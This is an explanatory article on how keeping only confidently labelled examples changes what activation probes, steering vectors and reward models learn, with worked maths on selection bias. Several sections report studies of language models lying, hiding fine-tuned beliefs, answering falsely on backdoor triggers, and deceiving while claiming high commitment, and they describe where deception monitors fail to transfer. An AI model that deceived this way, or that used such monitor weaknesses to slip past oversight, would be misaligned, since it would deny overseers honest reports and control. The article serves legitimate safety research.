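# How keeping only confident examples changes what probes, steering vectors and reward models learn

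## How probes, steering vectors and reward models are fitted

Probes, steering vectors and reward models are tools for overseeing large language models. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a property such as harmful intent from the numbers a model computes internally. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to those internal numbers to change what the model writes. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and developers train other models to raise that score. All three are fitted to labelled examples, and developers often discard the examples whose labels are doubtful. This makes the data cleaner, but it can also mean that the tool is first applied to a doubtful case only once it is in use.

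*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, built at Reflection AI, that gives a harm score to every token (a word or piece of a word) passing through the company's model. Some activities are easy to classify. Under the paper's policy, developing a patch is always harmless, and deploying a worm or stealing credentials is always harmful. Scanning a network is harder to classify because it is harmful only if its purpose is.

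Suppose a user asks the model to list every machine on a company's network and mark the ones with outdated software. The list could help an administrator plan updates or an intruder plan a break-in. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call such a request dual-use in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, meaning that its intent is neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. These requests are difficult more because of their purpose than their topic. For their test set *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, varying only how the request frames the intent.

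Reflection AI's team used a language model as a judge to work through a set of policy questions about each stretch of conversation in its training data. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the stretch got no label. It stayed in the conversation as context but added nothing to the training loss, the error total that training is meant to reduce. The finished probe will still give the scan request a score. That score depends on how the fit extends from the clear cases to this one, which depends on what the fit consists of.

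### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) uses activations from layer 31 of this model to build a monitor for conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A request of 50 tokens yields 50 activations at that layer, and one of the paper's simpler probes averages them into a single vector $h$.

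Think of $h$ as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. The hypothesis behind linear probes is that a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that texts in which the concept is more strongly present lie further along it. If $w$ is the direction, the probe's score is the dot product

$$s = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$$

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this score, which belongs to one prompt, from the probe's accuracy, which belongs to a whole set of labelled prompts. The distinction matters for the scan request because a probe can have excellent accuracy on a dataset and still give a meaningless score to a prompt unlike anything in it. Good accuracy also doesn't prove that $w$ is the direction of the concept, since it may be the direction of something that usually accompanies the concept.

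### Three ways to find the direction

Give harmful examples the label $y = 1$ and harmless ones $y = 0$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes. The simplest direction is the difference in means,

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

A difference-of-means vector depends only on the two class averages. Every example in a class has equal weight, however close it is to the other class, and the spread of examples around each average doesn't affect the vector.

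Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, takes the scatter into account. It uses the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, a table that records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. The direction is the same difference, corrected by the inverse of that table:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

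A made-up example with two coordinates shows what the correction does. Let the class means differ by $(2, 1)$, and let the variance within each class be 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, with no correlation. The difference in means points along $(2, 1)$, so it relies mostly on the first coordinate. LDA divides each entry by its variance and gets $(0.5, 1)$, which relies mostly on the second, because the first coordinate has twice the gap but four times the variance. The classes lie 1.21 within-class standard deviations of the score apart along the difference in means and 1.41 apart along the LDA direction, which is the largest separation any direction gives.

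The correction needs a lot of data. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training examples, fewer than the 8,192 dimensions, and a covariance table estimated from so few has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, get around this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ before inverting:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

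With a very large $\lambda$, this is the difference in means again. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the covariance matters more, and if $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, the limit as $\lambda \to 0$ is LDA.

Logistic regression takes a different route. It models the probability that an example is harmful as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i [\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,]$. The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During the search each example pulls on $w$ in proportion to its current error, $y_i - p_i$. A harmful example with $w \cdot h + b = 4$ already has $p = 0.982$, so its pull is 0.018. A harmful example exactly on the boundary has $p = 0.5$ and pulls about 28 times as hard. The method therefore depends most on examples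 near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. To the extent that these are also the ones a judge finds doubtful, a filter for clear labels removes the examples that logistic regression would have used most.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the LDA direction when data is unlimited and the two classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance. Real probes are often fitted in conditions far from these. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction typically separates the training classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression with little penalty on the size of $w$ then tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The few examples at the edges of that gap determine this direction. Removing the same examples may therefore affect the three methods differently.

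### Direction, threshold and probability scale

A fitted probe has three separate parts: a direction, a threshold and a probability scale. The direction ranks requests from least to most harmful. The threshold is the score above which the monitor acts. The probability scale converts a score into a probability, such as a 70% chance that the request is harmful.

Production systems keep these apart. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision of a probe $f$ on activations $X$ as

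$$\text{flag if } \sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau.$$

Here $b$ is learned in training along with the probe's weights, and the threshold $\tau$ is chosen afterwards. The team at Google DeepMind chooses the $\tau$ that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on separate validation data, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues choose theirs so that the probe flags at most 1% or 5% of the harmless conversations in their validation data. They then keep this threshold fixed, so the false-alarm rate on other data can be higher or lower.

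The scale can also come from a separate step. A support vector machine, another linear method, yields a direction and a boundary but no probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds probabilities afterwards with Platt scaling, which fits $p = \sigma(as + c)$ to scores $s$ and known labels. This step changes only $a$ and $c$, so a team can correct a bad scale without changing the direction.

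A selection rule can also damage only one of the direction, the threshold and the probabilities. If a team removes the trickiest harmless requests from its validation data only, the direction does not change, but the threshold ends up too low, and the monitor raises more false alarms in use than the team planned for. If the team instead discards requests on which annotators split, and keeps the rest with their majority label, the probabilities may become too extreme while the ranking and the threshold remain sound. The direction itself is at risk when the discarded requests were the ones in which, for example, alarming vocabulary appeared without harmful intent, or the reverse.

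### Using a direction to change behaviour

Steering runs the same geometry in reverse. While the model is producing text, an engineer intercepts the activation at one layer and replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. All later layers compute from $h'$ instead of $h$, so the probabilities of the next words shift. A common choice for $v$ is the difference in means, and with $\alpha = 1$ it carries the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. Subtracting it does the opposite.

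A steering vector has no threshold or probability scale, so its effect depends only on its direction and strength. Increasing the strength also disturbs text unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that produce the same side effect, which they measure as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

The best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best for steering. In the two-coordinate example, LDA detects best, with $(0.5, 1)$, but the class averages differ along $(2, 1)$. Steering along $(0.5, 1)$ moves an activation mostly along the second coordinate, where the classes differ less. LDA favors that coordinate because activations vary less along it within each class, which helps detection but has no obvious value for steering. A change in within-class scatter alone, with both averages fixed, would therefore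 change an LDA probe but not a difference-in-means steering vector.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it hard to grade an answer on an absolute scale and easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models therefore usually learn from comparisons. A typical one is a language model whose final layer produces a single number, $r(x, A)$, for answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

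$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

The modelled probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities the same. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons.

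If the score were a fixed direction times an activation, $r = w \cdot h$, the formula would become $\sigma(w \cdot (h_A - h_B))$, which is logistic regression on differences between activations, with no bias term $b$. In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network too, so the activations change along with the direction, but each comparison's effect on the update still scales with its error.

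Under this formula, the model learns from split votes that two answers are close in quality. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of $A$, the score gap that fits their votes is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If every annotator prefers $A$, no finite gap fits perfectly. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until something else in training limits it.

### Measuring the result

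The most common measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn harmful request scores above a randomly drawn harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. (For the two-coordinate example, with bell-shaped classes, it would be 0.80 along the difference in means and 0.84 along the LDA direction.) Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that the AUROC needs no threshold and stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. A probe with a bad threshold or a bad scale can therefore still have a high AUROC.

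Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator experiences. It is the share of harmful requests that exceed a threshold set so that, for instance, only 1% of harmless requests do. When harm is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Among a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful, a monitor with 50% recall catches 500 and raises almost 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in twenty is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues argue that much higher false-positive rates are acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check that uses more compute.

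Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the requests that a well-calibrated monitor scores at 0.7 should turn out to be harmful. Calibration depends on how common harm is. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. Suppose a monitor was perfectly calibrated on such data and was then used on a stream where only one request in a thousand is high-stakes. Even if the requests in each class looked the same, a score of 0.5 would now correspond to about a one in a thousand chance that a request is high-stakes.

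### Where the examples drop out

For a probe, the whole process looks like this:

```
Collect texts
      |
A judge labels each text  -------->  DROP: doubtful labels
      |
The model processes the texts  --->  DROP: texts the model itself
      |                                    gets wrong or is unsure about
Fit the direction
      |
Set threshold and scale
on validation texts  ------------->  often after the same drops
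      |
Measure on test texts  ----------->  often after the same drops
      |
Deploy  -------------------------->  no drops: every request gets a score
```

McKenzie and colleagues filtered their texts at the labelling stage. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale. They then removed texts with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8. One removed text was a sentence about disclosing an error to protect "our integrity", where the stakes could be high or low. For a reward model, the equivalent step is to remove comparisons on which annotators disagree.

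In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) keep an email for a spam probe only if the studied model leans towards the right answer when asked directly. They suggest a stricter version that would also require a minimum margin.

The lower half of the diagram matters as much as the upper half. McKenzie and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to their test data as to their training data, though one appendix gives a looser confidence cut-off of 6 for the test data. Alfano and colleagues exclude the stretches that their judge could not settle from both the loss and the evaluation. An AUROC computed this way measures performance only on requests that were clear enough to keep. The filter would have removed the request to scan the company network, which gave no reason for the scan.

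## What counts as a confident example, and why others are dropped

An example can count as confident for at least five reasons. The studied model may be sure of its answer. A judge model that assigns the labels may give an extreme score. Human annotators may agree on the label. The item may be easy, meaning that a classifier learns it early in training and rarely gets it wrong. Or the item may be familiar, because the same fact or phrase appeared many times in the studied model's training data.

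"Paris is the capital of France" passes all five tests, but harder items pass only some. The table gives plausible outcomes for four harder items when the annotators can consult a reference book.

| Item | Model sure? | Judge's score extreme? | Annotators agree? | Easy? | Familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misconception the model shares, such as "lightning never strikes the same place twice" | Yes, wrongly | Yes, and wrongly if the judge shares it | Yes | No, the correct label looks like a mistake | Yes |
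| An obscure fact, such as who was mayor of a small town in 1954 | No | Only if the judge can look it up | Yes | No | No |
| A value question on which people split evenly, such as whether eating meat is wrong | Possibly | Depends on its instructions | No | No | Yes |
| A sentence with two readings, such as "the chicken is ready to eat" | Yes, if it settles on one reading | Yes, if it misses the other reading | Only if they all read it the same way | Depends on the labels | Yes |

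Which examples are kept therefore depends on the test. A filter on the model's confidence keeps the misconception and drops the mayor example. A filter on annotator agreement keeps both but drops the question about meat, which the model may answer confidently.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and disagreement over values

An annotator who hesitates over the mayor lacks a fact that the town archive would supply. The chicken sentence is ambiguous, so an annotator can know everything about it and still be unable to choose. The remedy is more context or a label that allows both readings. People would still disagree about the meat question after research and added context, so the developer has to decide whose judgement the tool should follow or record the split. The request to scan a company network is ambiguous like the chicken sentence, because the user left out the purpose and expertise can't reveal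 it.

Dropping every doubtful example treats these three cases alike. The developer loses the mayor example, which a better judge could have labelled, and also removes the kinds of case in the other two examples, which will come up again in use.

Ambiguity also makes it hard to define a wrong label, as George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. If every input $x$ has one true class $f(x)$, a label is wrong when it differs from $f(x)$. But the truth may be a set of probabilities, with several classes possible for the same input. Their definition then needs a threshold $\tau$, and a label $y$ is wrong if

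$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) < \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, a label that has a 1% probability counts as an error, but if an input's labels split 60 to 40, neither counts as an error. The threshold therefore sets how much minority opinion a filter removes, and the data don't determine its value.

The probabilities are also unknown in practice. If a dataset has hundreds of similar requests and nearly all have the same label, a stray label is probably a mistake. If the labels split evenly, the requests are probably ambiguous. If there are only four similar requests and their labels are mixed, the requests could be ambiguous, one could be mislabeled, or they could fall on either side of a real boundary. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if more data would not remove it, and epistemic if it comes from having too little data.

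### How well automated methods find wrong labels

Most automated methods look for labels that are hard for a model to learn. In the general recipe that George and colleagues describe, a developer fits a model to the whole dataset and measures how badly it fits each label. The measure could be the loss, or the labelled class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The developer often repeats this at several points in training, or with models trained on different parts of the data, and combines the results into a trust score for each example. A filter then drops the examples with the lowest scores.

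The alternative is to count annotators' votes. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that disagreement among annotators can indicate an error when only one label can be correct. That is true of the mayor example, but not of the chicken and meat examples.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested in *VariErr NLI* whether such methods can tell errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

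By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The other 749 averaged 1.5 valid labels per pair. Ordinary data would have fewer, because the researchers drew these pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement. The procedure also left some doubt about what counts as an error. In one pair, the first sentence puts the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents and the second allows for as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the three colleagues accepted the annotator's reason for it.

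The researchers then had each method rank the labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and was 14.7 for a random one. Methods based on difficulty in training scored between 17.7 and 22.8. OpenAI's GPT-4, which also saw the written reasons, scored 31.3, and a count of the colleagues' approvals scored 46.5.

The 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious included 46 errors. Of the other 54, at most 11 came from pairs with a single valid label, so at least 43 were valid labels on pairs that had more than one. A team that cleaned its data by dropping these 100 labels would have removed about as many valid labels as errors.

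### The case for filtering

Developers who filter have good reasons to accept such losses. One is that wrong labels do a lot of damage in small training sets. Tyagi and Heimersheim fit probes with as few as one to ten positive examples, because they expect confirmed cases of misaligned behaviour to be rare. If one of three positive examples has the wrong label, a third of the class average comes from the wrong class.

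Mislabelling can harm logistic regression more, because mislabelled examples have the largest errors and so pull hardest on the direction. The harmful example with a score of 4 had a pull of only 0.018. If it were mislabelled "harmless", it would pull about 55 times as hard in the opposite direction.

Wrong labels can also be common. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, checked part of Liars' Bench, a published benchmark for lie detectors. That part counts an answer as a lie if the model answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in harmless settings and incorrectly when the question mentions harm. A second model disputed the official correct answer in 13% of the samples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The second model surely makes mistakes too, but if only half of its objections are right, the official answer is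 wrong for about one in six of the samples marked as lies.

George and colleagues say that losing some correctly labelled examples does no harm if enough representative ones remain. But rare examples, like mislabelled ones, are hard to learn, so a method that looks for difficulty may flag them by mistake, and removing them makes the finished tool worse on similar cases. Ambiguous examples may also be worth keeping. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, cites an experiment in which training on them improved a classifier's performance on data unlike its training set.

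Another reason to filter examples for honesty probes is that a false statement isn't always a lie. A model that repeats a misconception it holds is mistaken rather than dishonest, so a dishonesty probe should not flag it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* around this distinction. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They take the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

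To find that belief, Ren and colleagues ask the model about a proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies are inconsistent or show that the model doesn't know, they record "no belief". They then use a separate prompt to pressure the model to say something false, and compare its answer with the belief they found. The benchmark deliberately excludes obviously fictional settings, prompts that might change what the model believes, and subjective or widely debated questions, which would rule out the value question about meat.

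### Keeping only what the model knows

Tyagi and Heimersheim go a step further and require the belief to be correct. For spam, they judge which way the model leans by comparing its logits for "Yes" and "No". Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next word. Spam stays in the data only if

$$\text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}) > 0,$$

and an ordinary email stays only if the difference is below zero. For MASK, they keep a question only if the model answered the neutral belief prompts correctly.

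They call the threshold of zero permissive. It keeps a spam email even if the difference is only 0.1, which means the model favours "Yes" over "No" by about 52 to 48. They plan a stricter version with a minimum margin. If that margin were 2, only emails on which the model leans at least 88 to 12 would remain. They also suggest training a second probe to measure the model's belief and filtering by that probe's score.

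The main text describes a filter on the datasets in general, while the appendix specifically mentions the evaluation set for spam and the training activations for MASK. On a spam test set filtered this way, every spam email has a positive logit difference and every other email a negative one, so the logit difference has an AUROC of 1. No probe can do better than the model's own answers on this test, and the test can't show whether a probe would help with emails the model gets wrong. The experiments vary the number and balance of training examples but not the filter, so they don't measure its effect.

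On MASK, the filter removes the examples in which honesty and truth differ. These are honest mistakes, in which the model states a falsehood it believes, and accidental truths, in which it contradicts a false belief and happens to be right. In the remaining examples the model's belief is correct, so honest answers are true and lies are false, and a probe could score perfectly by tracking either honesty or truth. The MASK definition could label both kinds of removed example, and a developer could keep the honest mistakes as examples of honesty.

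However, the honest mistakes might add little to a probe's training. A probe's only input is the model's activations, and a model may process a misconception just as it processes a fact. If so, the probe cannot distinguish what is true from what the model believes. Comparing a probe trained with the honest mistakes to one trained without them would settle the question, but neither Ren and colleagues nor Tyagi and Heimersheim made that comparison.

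Cooney and colleagues also keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, in both training and test data. For one of their probes, they ask the model afterwards whether it lied, and discard cases where it was honest but answers that it lied.

### Why confident labels for deception are hard to get

A team can sometimes manage with noisy training labels, but to judge a detector it needs test examples whose labels it trusts. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, the kind that worries them most. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. The paper gives three reasons why these examples are missing.

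An apparently deceptive act may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the listener is likely to believe.

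The model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in its reply, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid obvious fiction, but most of the models that Smith and colleagues questioned judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have prompted that answer.

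Finally, a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept saying so under most questioning, which they take as a sign that its belief had changed. But in the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again, so the same false statement could be a lie there and sincere in the first test.

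If the clearest examples are role-play and reflexes, a filter for clear labels favours them. Their labels are clear because the developer wrote the instruction or trained the response, which establishes that the model said something false on cue. A probe fitted to such examples may learn to recognise the cue or the performance, and it would still score well on a test set chosen in the same way. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether these detectors work on strategic deception, though they do not predict that they will fail.

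Cooney and colleagues provide some evidence on a related shift, from lies that a prompt requests to lies that fine-tuning instils. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is guessing. The median balanced accuracy of an activation probe with an established design fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on fine-tuned ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from a threshold that no longer suited the data. Their new probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

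A judge model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that show up in that reasoning. They describe the problem as circular because a tester must first detect a lie by some other means to prove that the model is lying. These results show poor transfer between kinds of lie, but they do not isolate the effect of filtering.

### Whether deceptive answers are less confident

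A confidence filter would also change the mix of cases if models were less confident when they deceive. Whether they are depends on which kind of confidence is measured. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each of their answers from 0 to 1 on belief, which is how likely the answer is to be correct, and on commitment, which is how firmly the model could defend it. A judge model labeled each answer as deceptive or non-deceptive, choosing non-deceptive when there was too little evidence.

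Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, often deceived without being told to say anything false. Under a neutral prompt, their deceptive answers scored 0.22 to 0.49 lower than their other answers on belief, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on commitment. Pressing a model for maximum certainty widened the gap between commitment and belief. On one set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen's average commitment to deliberately false answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed below 0.1.

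Low reported belief separated Qwen's deceptive answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88 on one benchmark. If the belief ratings in each group were bell-shaped with equal spread, keeping only answers rated above a cut-off midway between the two groups' averages would retain about 80% of the non-deceptive answers and 20% of the deceptive ones. Filtering on commitment would change the mix less, since its AUROC was 0.73. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead filter by what the model says when asked neutrally, regardless of how sure it is of the lie. Asad and colleagues used the ratings to detect deception and did not train a probe on filtered data, so the effect on a probe remains an inference.

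The deceptive answers that passed a filter on reported belief would not be typical either. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared in the prompt. For two of these models, the average reported belief in the false answers was 0.84 and 0.87. The filter would keep most of these answers, which are close to the trained reflexes that Smith and colleagues hesitate to call deception.

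## When dropping examples changes the learned direction

Filtering a probe's training examples doesn't always change what the probe learns. Statisticians study the effect of such filtering as selection bias, the error that arises when a sample differs systematically from the cases it is meant to represent. James Heckman's 1979 correction adjusts a linear regression using each observation's estimated chance of entering the sample.

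Cleaning data can cause the same problem. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Storkey gives the example of researchers who collect handwritten characters and discard the illegible ones. If people write some characters less clearly than others, those characters become too rare in the training data.

### What the filter selects on

Let $s = 1$ if the filter keeps an example with activation $h$ and label $y$. The score that logistic regression fits, $w \cdot h + b$, is an estimate of the log-odds of harm: the logarithm of the probability that a request is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. Among the kept examples, Bayes' rule gives

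$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid h, s=1)}{P(y=0\mid h, s=1)} = \log\frac{P(y=1\mid h)}{P(y=0\mid h)} + \log\frac{P(s=1\mid h, y=1)}{P(s=1\mid h, y=0)}.$$

The left side is what the probe can learn from the kept examples, and the first term on the right is what the team wants it to learn. The last term, which the filter adds, compares the chance of keeping a harmful request with the chance of keeping a harmless one that has the same activation.

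Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, classifies selection by what $s$ depends on. If $s$ depends on nothing, the kept examples are a smaller random sample. If $s$ depends only on the features, statisticians call this covariate shift. A rule that drops every request on which the studied model is unsure is of this second kind, provided that $h$ determines the model's confidence and the rule ignores the label. Harmful and harmless requests with the same activation are then equally likely to be kept, so the last term is $\log 1 = 0$.

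Selection may instead depend only on the label. Suppose a team balances its classes by keeping every harmful request but only one in ten harmless requests. The last term is then $\log 10$, or 2.3, at every activation, which raises $b$ but doesn't change $w$. The class averages don't change either, so the difference in means stays the same. Only the threshold is wrong, and Hein derives the correction in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. The monitor should call a request harmful when its estimated probability of being harmful exceeds $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or 0.91, rather than 0.5.

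Dropping examples can change the learned direction when selection depends on the label and the features together. Suppose 60% of the requests with a given activation are harmful, but the judge confirms harmless requests more readily than harmful ones, so the filter keeps 90% of the harmless requests and 30% of the harmful ones. Only a third of the kept requests are then harmful, and the probe learns to classify requests with that activation as harmless. If 99% of the requests were harmful, the same filter would do little damage, because 97% of the kept ones would still be harmful. By the equation above, a verdict flips exactly when the filter's term has the opposite sign to the true log-odds and is larger in magnitude. Hein proves an equivalent condition. Borderline requests have true log-odds close to zero, so a biased filter flips their verdicts first.

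A third variable can have the same effect even if the filter never uses the label. Suppose half of the requests to list every machine on a company's network are harmful, and the judge can settle one only if the user later explains the purpose, which 80% of administrators and 20% of intruders do. Keeping only the conversations with an explanation lowers the share of harmful requests from 50% to 20%. A probe that reads the activation at the original request doesn't have access to the explanation. According to Zadrozny, learning the right relationship from such a sample requires the variable that controlled the selection, for the dropped examples as well as the kept ones.

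### When logistic regression is safe

Covariate shift doesn't change the true log-odds at any activation, but the probe still has to estimate them. Zadrozny simulated the simplest case by drawing 1,000 points between −10 and 10, labelling them at random according to a logistic curve, and keeping each with a probability that rose with its value. Few points remained at the low end, but logistic regression still recovered the same curve.

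Zadrozny then sampled training data from Adult, a standard dataset of census records, so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. The extra error from this bias in logistic regression shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, became less accurate with more biased data.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of why logistic regression recovers the right direction. At any activation, the true probabilities give the highest expected log-likelihood, which is the quantity logistic regression maximises. If some $w$ and $b$ produce the true probabilities everywhere, no other values can do better at any activation, so none can do better on any mixture of activations. Changing the mixture therefore can't make a wrong direction look better than the right one, but it can remove the examples needed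 to tell them apart.

The proof also requires the formula to be correct. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that with a correct model and plenty of data, an unweighted fit is the best choice. If the model is incorrect, weighting each example by how common its features are in the population relative to the sample is better.

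*An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, by Fan, Davidson and colleagues including Zadrozny, corrects Zadrozny's original claim that logistic regression is immune to covariate shift. Whether it is immune depends on the dataset. A straight line fitted to a curve follows the curve wherever most of the data lie, so a different sample gives a different line. Suppose alarming vocabulary is good evidence of harm in blatant requests but poor evidence in borderline ones, because both administrators and intruders talk about exploits. A linear probe has only one weight for vocabulary, so a probe fitted only to blatant requests will give vocabulary too much weight in borderline ones, even though the filter never used the labels.

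Such errors can be small in practice. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two internet newsgroups a post came from, using either a random sample of posts or only the older ones. Across six pairs of newsgroups, the error rate of logistic regression differed by at most half a percentage point between the two samples. On one pair, however, a decision tree's error rate rose from 10.5% to 20.3%. The older posts were selected by date, not by filtering out doubtful ones.

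The difference in means lacks the protection that logistic regression has under certain conditions. Dropping examples based on their features usually shifts the class averages, even when the relationship between activation and label stays the same.

### A worked example with a misleading cue

Suppose each request has two features. The target, $t$, measures how harmful its purpose is, and the cue, $c$, measures how alarming its vocabulary is. The two are independent and standard normal. A request is harmful exactly when $t > 0$, regardless of its vocabulary. A judge influenced by vocabulary scores each request by $t + c$ and calls it harmful if the score is positive.

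Among all harmful requests, $t$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, and $c$ averages 0. Among harmless requests, $t$ averages −0.80 and $c$ again averages 0. The difference in means is therefore $(1.60, 0)$, which points exactly along $t$.

Now suppose the team also has correct labels from experts and, to be safe, keeps a request only if the judge's label matches the expert label. We can plot each request as a point, with $t$ on the horizontal axis and $c$ on the vertical axis. Because $t$ and $c$ are independent standard normals, a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the fraction of requests in a wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

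The truly harmful requests lie between −90° and 90° from the $t$ axis, while the judge labels requests harmful between −45° and 135°. The filter keeps the harmful requests where these ranges overlap, from −45° to 90°. That is 135° out of 180°, so it drops 25% of the harmful requests and, by symmetry, 25% of the harmless ones. The average of the kept harmful requests lies along the middle of their range, at 22.5°, and the average of the kept harmless ones lies directly opposite. The difference in means is now $(1.82, 0.75)$, which is turned 22.5° towards the cue.

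A probe with this direction and a threshold of zero classifies requests between −67.5° and 112.5° as harmful. It classifies all the kept requests correctly. The dropped harmful requests lie between −90° and −45°, and the probe's boundary cuts this range in half, so it classifies 50% of the dropped requests correctly. Its overall accuracy is $0.75 \times 100\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 87.5\%$, compared with 100% for a probe fitted to all the requests.

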